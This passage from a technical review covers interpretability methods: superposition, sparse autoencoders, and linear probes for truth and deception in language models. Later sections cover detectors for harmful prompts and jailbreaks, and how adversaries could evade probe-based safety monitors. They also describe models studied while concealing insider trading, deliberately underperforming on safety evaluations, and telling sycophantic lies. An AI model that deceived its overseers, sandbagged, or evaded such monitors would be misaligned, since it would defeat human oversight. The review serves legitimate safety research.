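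Park replied that the joy plot hadn't used an estimated vector for joy, and that estimating vectors for both emotions gave a cosine of 0.22. The group also added two baselines to the hierarchy experiment. The first replaced each category's parent with a random category, which moved the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector far from zero. The second shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. At first, the vectors were still orthogonal after shuffling, because every word in a child category also belongs to its parent category. When the group estimated parent and child from separate random samples of 70% of the words, the cosines fell to around −0.2 with shuffling but stayed near zero without it.

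Lee and colleagues later judged the contrast with random parents to be largely trivial, and simple algebra supports this. For a child vector c and a random parent r, (c − r)·r = c·r − r·r. In high dimensions c·r is close to zero, so the result is about −r·r, which is not close to zero. If the vectors have equal length, the cosine between c − r and r is about −0.71 whatever the model has learned.

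This criticism does not apply to the shuffling test, but that test shows less than it appears to. When the vectors are shuffled, a category's average is mostly sampling noise, which differs from one sample to the next. Words in a real category share a component that appears in both samples' averages. The test is therefore good evidence that real categories have stable directions, but weaker evidence that hierarchy itself produces right angles.

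*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another, and finds it in both simple word vectors and large language models. It concludes that the geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps map concept vectors from one language onto their counterparts in another. They did the mapping with a rotation, with and without whitening the two spaces first. As a control, they whitened with fake covariance matrices that had the real amounts of variance but in random directions. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, real whitening beat no whitening 50.3% of the time, and fake whitening did so 51.0% of the time.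 The directions in the real covariance matrices therefore gave no detectable benefit. This counts against one use of the causal inner product, but it doesn't test whether separable concepts are orthogonal within a single model.

For alignment, the bigger limitation may be the range of concepts the method can handle. It works only for concepts that single tokens can express, which Sakata and colleagues note excludes a name like "Babe Ruth". Golechha and colleagues add that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way. Like Park and colleagues' other proofs, the derivation also applies only to the last layer. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) develops another geometry for that layer and leaves the middle layers to future research.

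### Shared means and dominant dimensions

The 1/√d baseline applies to vectors that are spread evenly in all directions, but activations aren't. Acharya and colleagues summarise earlier studies which found that activations cluster in a narrow cone, and that a few dimensions, often linked to word frequency, have far more variance than the rest.

Two activations with a large shared mean can have a cosine near 1 even if they differ from that mean in exactly opposite directions. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. After we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. Difference-in-means vectors avoid this problem because subtracting one group's mean from the other's cancels whatever the two groups have in common.

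Subtracting the mean doesn't remove dominant dimensions. For random vectors with 4,096 dimensions and a mean of zero, a typical cosine is about 0.016 in size if the variance is spread evenly across the dimensions. If one dimension has as much variance as all the others combined, the typical size rises to about 0.34. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore ordinary when one dimension dominates this much, though it would be extremely unlikely if the variance were even.

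In real networks, variance is much larger in some directions than in others. For representative models, Acharya and colleagues report condition numbers (the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest) from about 2,600 to 284,000 for the unembedding covariance. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that the feature directions they learn are also unevenly spread, with variances that follow a power law. The power law was steepest in the middle layers, where researchers do much of their probing and steering.

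Concepts may also lie mostly outside the dominant dimensions. Acharya and colleagues ranked directions by the variance of the unembedding vectors and measured how much of each concept vector lay along them. On average across 17 models, the top directions needed to capture half of a concept vector's squared length accounted for 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for a random vector. The gap varied widely between models, and one Llama model showed almost none on this measure. Still, a raw cosine between two activations could mostly reflect word frequency while the concept of interest lies in the lower-variance dimensions.

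### Interpreting a cosine of 0 or 0.8

If the steering vectors for two traits have a cosine of 0, adding one to an activation doesn't change the activation's dot product with the other. It may still change the second trait, because the probe for that trait can differ from its steering vector. Features along orthogonal directions need not be statistically independent. If every activation is either (0, 0) or (1, 1), the coordinate axes are orthogonal, but the two coordinates are always equal. Later layers can also combine orthogonal features, as OthelloGPT would have to do to work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

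A cosine of 0.8 is more informative, since in 4,096 evenly used dimensions it is about 50 standard deviations above the average for random vectors. The two vectors must have something in common, but it could be a dominant dimension or a shared prompt format rather than a shared concept. A useful control is to build vectors for unrelated concepts from the same model, with the same kind of prompts. If those also have cosines near 0.8, the original 0.8 is little evidence that the two traits are related. Comparisons between the directions found in different misaligned models need this control as well.

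Even if two unit vectors really do have a cosine of 0.8, they are 37 degrees apart, and the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has length 0.6. Whether that part matters depends on what the later layers do with it. A more direct test of independence is to steer along each trait's vector and measure the other trait, both with that trait's probe and in the model's behaviour. The result doesn't depend on the choice of inner product, provided the researcher converts the probes and steering vectors correctly whenever the coordinates change.

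## Packing many features into few dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model probably has to represent far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks do this through superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This causes interference, where an active feature adds a small false signal to the readings of others.

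### What the toy models learned

To find out whether training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built small networks and artificial data in which they knew the true features. Each input x was a list of feature strengths. A strength was zero with some probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into a shorter vector h and then reconstruct it:

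h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ estimates each feature by taking the dot product of the compressed vector with that feature's direction, b adds a constant to each estimate, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers had marked as important.

When all five features were always active, the network used its two dimensions to give the two most important features orthogonal directions, and it ignored the other three. As the features became sparser, meaning active less often, it began to store more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When all five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

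A version without the ReLU never stored extra features, because interference always raised the loss by at least as much as storing them lowered it. The ReLU reduces this harm by setting negative interference to zero, and a negative bias b can also remove small positive interference.

The pentagon shows how far this filtering goes. Label the features A to E in order around it, and suppose that each is either 0 or 1. If every direction has length 1.20 and every entry of b is −0.45, the network's outputs are:

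| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reconstructs A perfectly when A is alone. When A and C are active together, it misses both and outputs some B, whose direction lies between theirs. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the rest, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs, so the pentagon is worth its occasional errors. At 50%, two or more would be active together on 81% of inputs.

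In a toy model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the feature directions formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. They suspected that this regularity was partly specific to their model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studied similar models and found that the lengths of the feature vectors still clustered near 0 and 1, so the network either stored a feature or dropped it. Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, controlled how many features the network stored.

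Correlations between features also shaped the arrangement. Features that tended to occur together got orthogonal directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. When space was tighter still, the network merged them into one. Features that never occurred together tended to interfere, by pointing in opposite directions where possible. The angle between two feature vectors can therefore reflect how often the features occur together in the training data, rather than how similar they are in meaning.

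An attacker can also exploit interference by adding small amounts of many unimportant features to shift the reading of an important one. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from interference.

### Interference in 4,096 dimensions

Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has d = 4,096 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features it stores or how many are active at once. If the feature directions were random, the typical cosine between two of them would be 1/√d = 1/64 (about 0.016), which gives a useful first estimate of the interference.

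Suppose 50 features are active with strength 1, and we read an absent feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation. The reading is a sum of 50 random cosines, which partly cancel because their signs vary. Its typical size is √50/64, or about 0.11. With 400 active features, it is √400/64, or about 0.31.

An active feature contributes 1 to its own reading, so we might count a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. If the model stores a million features and 50 are active, this threshold would produce about three false alarms. With 400 active, it would produce about 55,000 false alarms and miss about 22 of the active features. Whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for a million features therefore depends on how many are active at once.

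These figures describe typical combinations of active features, and some combinations are much worse. By a standard estimate, √(2 ln(2m)/d) for m features in d dimensions, the largest overlap between one direction and a million random others is about 0.084. Twelve active features with overlaps of that size and the same sign would add up to 1.01, which would look just like a true signal. Overlaps that large are very rare, so even the worst combination chosen from a million features would need about 15 active features to reach the same total.

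Interference affects the connections between layers too. A weight that seems to link two features may exist only because their directions overlap with those of other features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue for describing a model's circuits in general, rather than explaining its behaviour on one example.

### How many dimensions does linear reading need?

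Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the conditions for ruling out bad combinations altogether. They assume that at most k of the m features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and that the activation is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its strength. The decoder, the rule for reading the features back, must recover every strength to within an error ε, whichever features are active.

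If the decoder can be nonlinear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classic result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few measurements. One such decoder picks the list of feature strengths with the smallest total size among all those that would produce the activation exactly. Unlike a single dot product, it can assign zero strength to a feature whose small reading comes entirely from its overlap with another.

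A linear decoder, which reads each feature with one fixed probe, needs many more dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary and about k² log m are enough. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they are better for comparing growth rates than calculating exact sizes. The table starts from a million features with 10 active.

| Decoder | Dimensions, up to a constant | Increase if k doubles | Increase if m doubles |
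|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 1.9 times | 6% |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 2.9 times | 6% |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 4 times | 5% |

A model needs few extra dimensions to represent a larger set of features, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It needs many more dimensions if it has to use more of those features at once.

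The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random vectors. Each feature gets a vector whose entries are +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and the same vector serves as its probe. The chance that two vectors have a dot product larger than ε/k shrinks exponentially as d grows. With about k² log m dimensions, the dot products of all pairs are probably below ε/k. The k active features then add less than k × ε/k = ε to any reading.

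To prove that a linear decoder can't work with many fewer dimensions, Garg and colleagues consider an m-by-m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of feature i's probe with feature j's vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the other entries are the interference. Since the probes and vectors have only d coordinates, the rank of the matrix is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, some interference must exceed ε/k.

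The proof needs k features that interfere with the same probe, so one bad pair is not enough for a contradiction. But Alon's theorem applies to any group of about m/(4k) features, so every such group contains a bad pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough bad pairs for some probe to pick up interference above ε/k from at least 2k features. At least k of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction, and if those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

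Putting a threshold or a ReLU after each probe doesn't avoid the problem. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for a decoder that only has to detect whether each feature is present.

The k² comes from requiring the decoder to work for every possible combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if the directions are random, about k log m dimensions are enough for a linear decoder to handle any given set of k features with high probability. For a million features, 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.5, the random construction in the first proof guarantees success for every set of up to 4 active features. Vompa's formula allows 26 active features with a 99% chance of success, assuming no other noise.

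The typical case is probably the better guide to how a network performs on ordinary text, but the worst case matters more for a safety monitor, because someone trying to evade it can search for unusual combinations of features. The directions in a trained model also aren't random. Vompa points out that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so that each strengthens the other's reading. This overlap could mislead a probe on a phrase like "Christmas in July".

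### Feature vectors and probes can point in different directions

Garg and colleagues show that reading features linearly requires each feature's vector to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes. This differs from the common description of superposition as a set of nearly orthogonal feature vectors.

After the change of coordinates in the previous section, the two features' vectors were 45 degrees apart, but the probes still gave the right readings because each probe was orthogonal to the other feature's vector.

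The mismatch can be extreme. For example, feature i could have the feature vector uᵢ + 3a and the probe uᵢ + 3b, where a, b and all the uᵢ are unit vectors nearly orthogonal to one another. Any two feature vectors then have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes, but a feature's own vector and probe have a cosine of only about 0.1. With enough dimensions, the probes still recover every strength to within ε.

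This construction depends on long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if every vector and probe has a length close to 1 and the errors are small, each feature's probe nearly matches its vector and different features are nearly orthogonal, as in the familiar picture. Without such a limit on length, a high cosine between two feature vectors doesn't show that the features interfere. A researcher can check for interference by taking the dot product of one feature's probe with the other's vector.

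### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, researchers don't know the features or their directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn both from a large collection of activations, without labels. It has two parts:

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz

The encoder, with weights E and constants c, turns an activation h into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of D, which make up the SAE's dictionary. Each latent has a probe, its row of E, and a feature vector, its column of D. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which of the two is the feature's "true" direction, and say that both are real and can differ.

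Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of z).

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation, and the second penalizes the use of many latents at once. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of latents that have no meaning on their own.

The second term also makes the SAE underestimate a feature's strength. If the true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss (1 − z)² + 0.2z is smallest at z = 0.9. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, proposed a design that reduces such side effects. Another common design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents.

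Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained several kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs had 8 or 16 times as many latents as dimensions, with 64, 128 or 256 latents active at a time. If the dictionary directions were random, the typical interference would be 0.125 with 64 active and 0.25 with 256.

An SAE encoder computes each latent with one dot product and a ReLU, so the limits on linear decoding apply to it. Vompa notes that a transformer can decode nonlinearly over several steps, and so could use features packed too tightly for an ordinary SAE to recover. Trained transformers may not do this, but as a remedy Vompa suggests an SAE that estimates the latents, calculates what the estimate leaves unexplained, and corrects it several times.

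Many SAE latents are interpretable. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes latents in R1 for behaviours such as backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Researchers have also used latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier, and to identify candidate biomarkers that a biology model had learned. These uses need only some of the latents to be meaningful, but the plan to check every feature for danger needs a dictionary that is close to complete and correct. There are several reasons to doubt that SAEs provide one.

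### Where the learned dictionary goes wrong

Even when features are perfectly linear, an SAE's sparsity penalty can favor latents that don't match them. Suppose a model stores "mammal" along a unit vector f₁ and "pig" along an orthogonal unit vector f₂. Every pig is a mammal, so text about pigs has the activation f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs this with two active latents of strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ. But the SAE could learn a "pig" latent that points along f₁ + f₂, and keep the "mammal" latent inactive whenever "pig" is active. The reconstruction is still perfect, and using a single latent of strength √2 reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

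This is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for such nested features, more absorption lowers the sparsity penalty with no loss of accuracy. The resulting gaps can be hard to predict. For example, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a latent for words that start with S that might fire on 95% of them but fail on an arbitrary 5%. A latent for deception could have the same kind of gap, and you couldn't tell from its label.

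The dictionary also depends on the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than SAEs trained with the penalty above.

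Making the dictionary larger doesn't settle which features are basic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a large SAE. The second SAE often broke the large SAE's latents into combinations of latents that resembled those of a smaller SAE. Other tests showed that SAE dictionaries were also incomplete. The paper concluded that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task, or look for another method if they want a unique list of features.

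A best dictionary may exist that current training fails to find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares features to words and gives conditions under which a smaller dictionary can't do better, because any dictionary with one word fewer that still describes everything perfectly must use twice as many words for some inputs. But this requires the activations to be exact sums of a few features, and some ambiguities can't be resolved from activations alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only tries to rebuild the activations can reliably separate them.

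SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, which still allows nearly 15% to go unexplained. The size of the unexplained share is a poor guide to its importance, because a safety-relevant feature could account for very little variance.

### Tests on harmful prompts and other tasks

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the dictionary, so researchers have tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an attempt to detect prompts that ask a model for something harmful. They trained detectors on Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous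 question in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and these did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes on the original activations. The SAE had evidently discarded some of the information about harmful intent, so the choice of latents was not the only problem. The model may not store harmful intent as one basic feature, and the linear probe may combine many features that happen to predict it. In that case, even with a complete list of basic features, we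 would still have to work out how to recognise harmful intent from them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They expected SAEs to help most when ordinary probes struggle, so they tried small training sets (down to two examples), uneven classes and wrong labels. For most of these conditions, they used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. With plenty of clean, balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

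SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when tested on altered data, such as text translated into another language. In the SAE probe for detecting the phrase "living room", one of the eight latents had a description about scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the results somewhat.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the team was "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. This is a good reason to be cautious about SAE successes that haven't been tested against strong baselines.

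SAEs did help Smith and colleagues debug their data. From the latents, they learned that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, and that a detector could have relied on this difference. They thought they could probably have found the problem another way, given more time. Overall, the results led them to make basic SAE research a lower priority.

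These experiments are strong evidence against using SAE latents as detectors when labelled examples are available. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to explore a model when researchers don't know what to look for, because a linear probe can only find a concept that someone has labelled.

### Can straight directions capture curved concepts?

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, but some concepts seem to lie along curves, such as a circle for the days of the week. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that every type of SAE is biased towards concepts whose shape fits its assumptions. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that superposition alone doesn't explain these curves, because storing many nearly orthogonal features gives no reason for the days of the week to form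 a circle.

An SAE can still represent a curve. A circle lies in a plane, so a few latents can span the plane and act as coordinates for every point on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The SAE could instead use a separate latent for each day, which they call shattering. Dilution lies between the two, with many partly redundant latents that cover overlapping stretches of the curve.

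The first test of SAEs used artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, they shattered the shapes, and with more, they diluted them.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. The reconstruction of each curve kept improving with more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. On the curve for calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that fired on years in the same decade. On the temperature curve, one latent at the cold end was labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and another at the opposite end was labelled as extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the model has a temperature scale.

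Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping latents that belong to the same curve. For colours, days and temperature, the cosine between decoder vectors failed to recover the groups. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked much better. This method also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

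They also suggest that curvature explains several earlier failures. Two SAEs could divide the same circle in different places, so their dictionaries would differ even if both were valid. This plausibly explains some of the variation between training runs. Curvature is a weaker explanation for the harmful-intent results, because a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly in the same model. Absorption can occur without curvature, as the pig example shows.

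Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose replacing single directions with blocks. A block is a small group of directions that switch on or off together, and when it is on, the activation can lie anywhere in the space they span. On artificial data, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The researchers had built this data with the structure that the method assumes, so the result mainly shows that the method works when its assumption is true.

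Their evidence from trained networks comes from vision models. In DINOv3, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did. Each block could use up to 16 dimensions but used about three on average. In InceptionV1, an older model, one block covered curves at every orientation, which earlier work had divided among many neurons and SAE latents. If language models store concepts the same way, a dictionary of blocks could be smaller and easier to interpret than a dictionary of directions. But it would still need to match a plain linear probe at detecting something like harmful intent, which SAEs failed to do in 2025.

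## Reading truth and deception with a linear probe

In the tests on harmful prompts, a plain linear probe beat detectors built from sparse autoencoders. Researchers have also used linear probes to try to detect when models are lying. The results show how a probe can score almost perfectly without measuring the property it is named after.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements that differ in truth and in as little else as possible, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The researcher runs the model on each statement and records the activation h at one layer and one token, often the final full stop.

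The next step is to fit the weights w and the constant b, which give each activation a score s = w·h + b. Logistic regression, the usual method, sets y to 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, then minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−ys)).

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses this loss for linear probes that detect sabotage. A true statement with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while a false one with the same score adds 2.13. Fitting the probe therefore pushes the scores of true and false statements to opposite sides of zero, without changing the model's weights.

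A difference-in-means vector can also serve as w. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions when an unrelated feature overlaps with truth. Suppose truth shifts the activation along (1, 0), while formality shifts it along (0.6, 0.8) and varies equally among true and false statements. The difference in means points along (1, 0). If formality varies enough, logistic regression moves towards (0.8, −0.6), which ignores formality because it is orthogonal to the formality direction. The difference in means then better estimates how the model stores truth, but logistic regression gives the better probe for this data.

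Finally, the researcher sets a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of ordinary honest answers exceed, and the detector flags any answer above it. Most papers also report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank them backwards. A probe with a perfect AUROC can still miss every lie. If all honest answers in some new setting score 1 and all lies score 2, the AUROC is 1, but a detector with its threshold already set at 3 flags none of the lies.

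### The argument for a lie detector

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A model that lies in this sense presumably still has the knowledge behind its usual answer. If its activations represent the lie as false, a probe trained on simple facts could detect this with very little compute, even when the model's answer and written reasoning look honest.

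This argument works only if the model represents falsehood along one direction, and uses the same direction for a false claim about Chicago as for a false claim to an auditor. The probe also has to track what the model represents as true, rather than something that correlated with truth in its training examples, such as plausible wording.

There is reason to expect language models to encode truth linearly to some extent. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In such data, whether the earlier statements are true helps predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts quickly, then took much longer to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

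### One truth direction, then two

Marks and Tegmark studied how LLaMA 2 represents simple statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. The probes detected more than how plausible the text was. For negated city statements, truth had a correlation of −0.63 with the probability the 70B model gave the text, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

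They also added each truth vector to the activations for false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means vector from city statements and their negations closed 85% of the gap between false and true statements, compared with 33% for the logistic regression vector. But a difference-in-means vector from likely and unlikely text, which contained no true or false statements, closed 70%, so the 85% is weaker evidence of a truth direction than it looks.

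Negation caused trouble for the single direction. In a middle layer of the 13B model, city statements separated into true and false along one axis, and their negations separated along another that was roughly orthogonal to it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions. One, g, tracks truth in general. The other, r, reverses for negated statements. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The truth-related part of the activation is then

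tg + tpr,

which is t(g + r) for affirmative statements and t(g − r) for negated ones. The dot product of g + r and g − r is |g|² − |r|² (the difference of their squared lengths). If g and r have the same length, a probe that points along g + r can't tell true negated statements from false ones. If r is longer, the probe ranks them backwards. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels r and leaves g.

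*Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built this way classified 95% of answers correctly in scenarios where the model produced its own lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether g might itself be a mixture of other features, and the researchers acknowledged they couldn't rule this out.

### Probes trained on instructed deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research extended probing from factual statements to purposeful deception. To train their best-known probe, they placed the same scientific facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest, then used logistic regression to distinguish the resulting activations. They tested their probes on Llama 3.3 70B as it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. *Probing and Steering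 for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression did better than difference-in-means and sparse autoencoder probes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting instructions.

These scores are impressive for situations unlike the training data. But the training text was the same true fact under both instructions, so the labels recorded which instruction the model had received, not whether it had lied.

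*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lying on request with lying unprompted more directly, using Llama 3.1 70B. The model was instructed to deceive in some scenarios and given only an incentive to deceive in others. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, below the 0.981 that probes trained on spontaneous deception reached on new spontaneous cases. The deception directions for the two settings had cos ​ine similarities of 0.44 to 0.52, compared with about 0.01 for random vectors.

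Luikham suggests that probes trained on spontaneous deception may have learned less about the setting, because another model labelled those answers by their content. The labels for instructed deception came from the instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. An AUROC of 0.918 is still some evidence that the two kinds of deception share something, at least in this one model.

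*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that lie-detection probes transfer across languages and model families. A probe trained on lies in English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. Probes trained on one model family had an average AUROC of 0.933 on others. Since activations from different models can have different dimensions, Nyoma replaced each activation with a list of its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts.

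The headline results rest on narrow evidence. The cross-family test used 24 facts and three models with only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The language test used one model and questions about capital cities. Nyoma produced most of the lies by proposing a fiction game to the model, whereas the honest prompts were short, direct questions. A probe could therefore have detected the game rather than the lying.

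Nyoma made the prompts equally long by adding filler to the honest ones. The language result held, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost zero. The drop could mean that length had driven the original result, or only that Phi-3 was sensitive to filler. A better control trained the probe on the fiction game and tested it on a bluffing game, or the reverse. Across model families, this gave a mean AUROC of 0.821. That rules out the simplest explanation, shared wording, but both games still include an instruction to mislead someone. *Rift* is decent evidence that small models respond similarly to such instructions, and much weaker evidence about lies that a model tells for its own reasons.

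### General and specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55). To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

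A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a general direction can exist even when probes trained on one kind of truth miss it. The researchers then removed the general directions by projection and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes classified truth well in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere. The "spectrum" is this mixture of general, partly shared and specific directions.

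Their other hard case depends partly on how a lie is defined. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest, then counted a true statement as the lie because it went against what the user expected. A probe for literal truth should rank these examples in the opposite order from their labels. If the joint probe scores well both here and on plain facts, it must respond to something more complicated than literal truth.

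Ying and colleagues could almost perfectly predict how well a probe would transfer from one dataset to another (R² = 0.98) by comparing probe weights with a covariance-weighted cosine:

w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)].

Here w_A and w_B are the probes trained on the two datasets, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test dataset. The ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite, but their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83.

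The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes its success less surprising. It also can't predict transfer to an unknown kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that kind.

Chat training seems to have made sycophantic lies harder to detect. In the 70B model, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on them before chat training and 0.62 afterwards. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the geometry of its truth directions and how well they generalised. They also found that truth directions appeared in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

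### When truth and the expected answer are the same label

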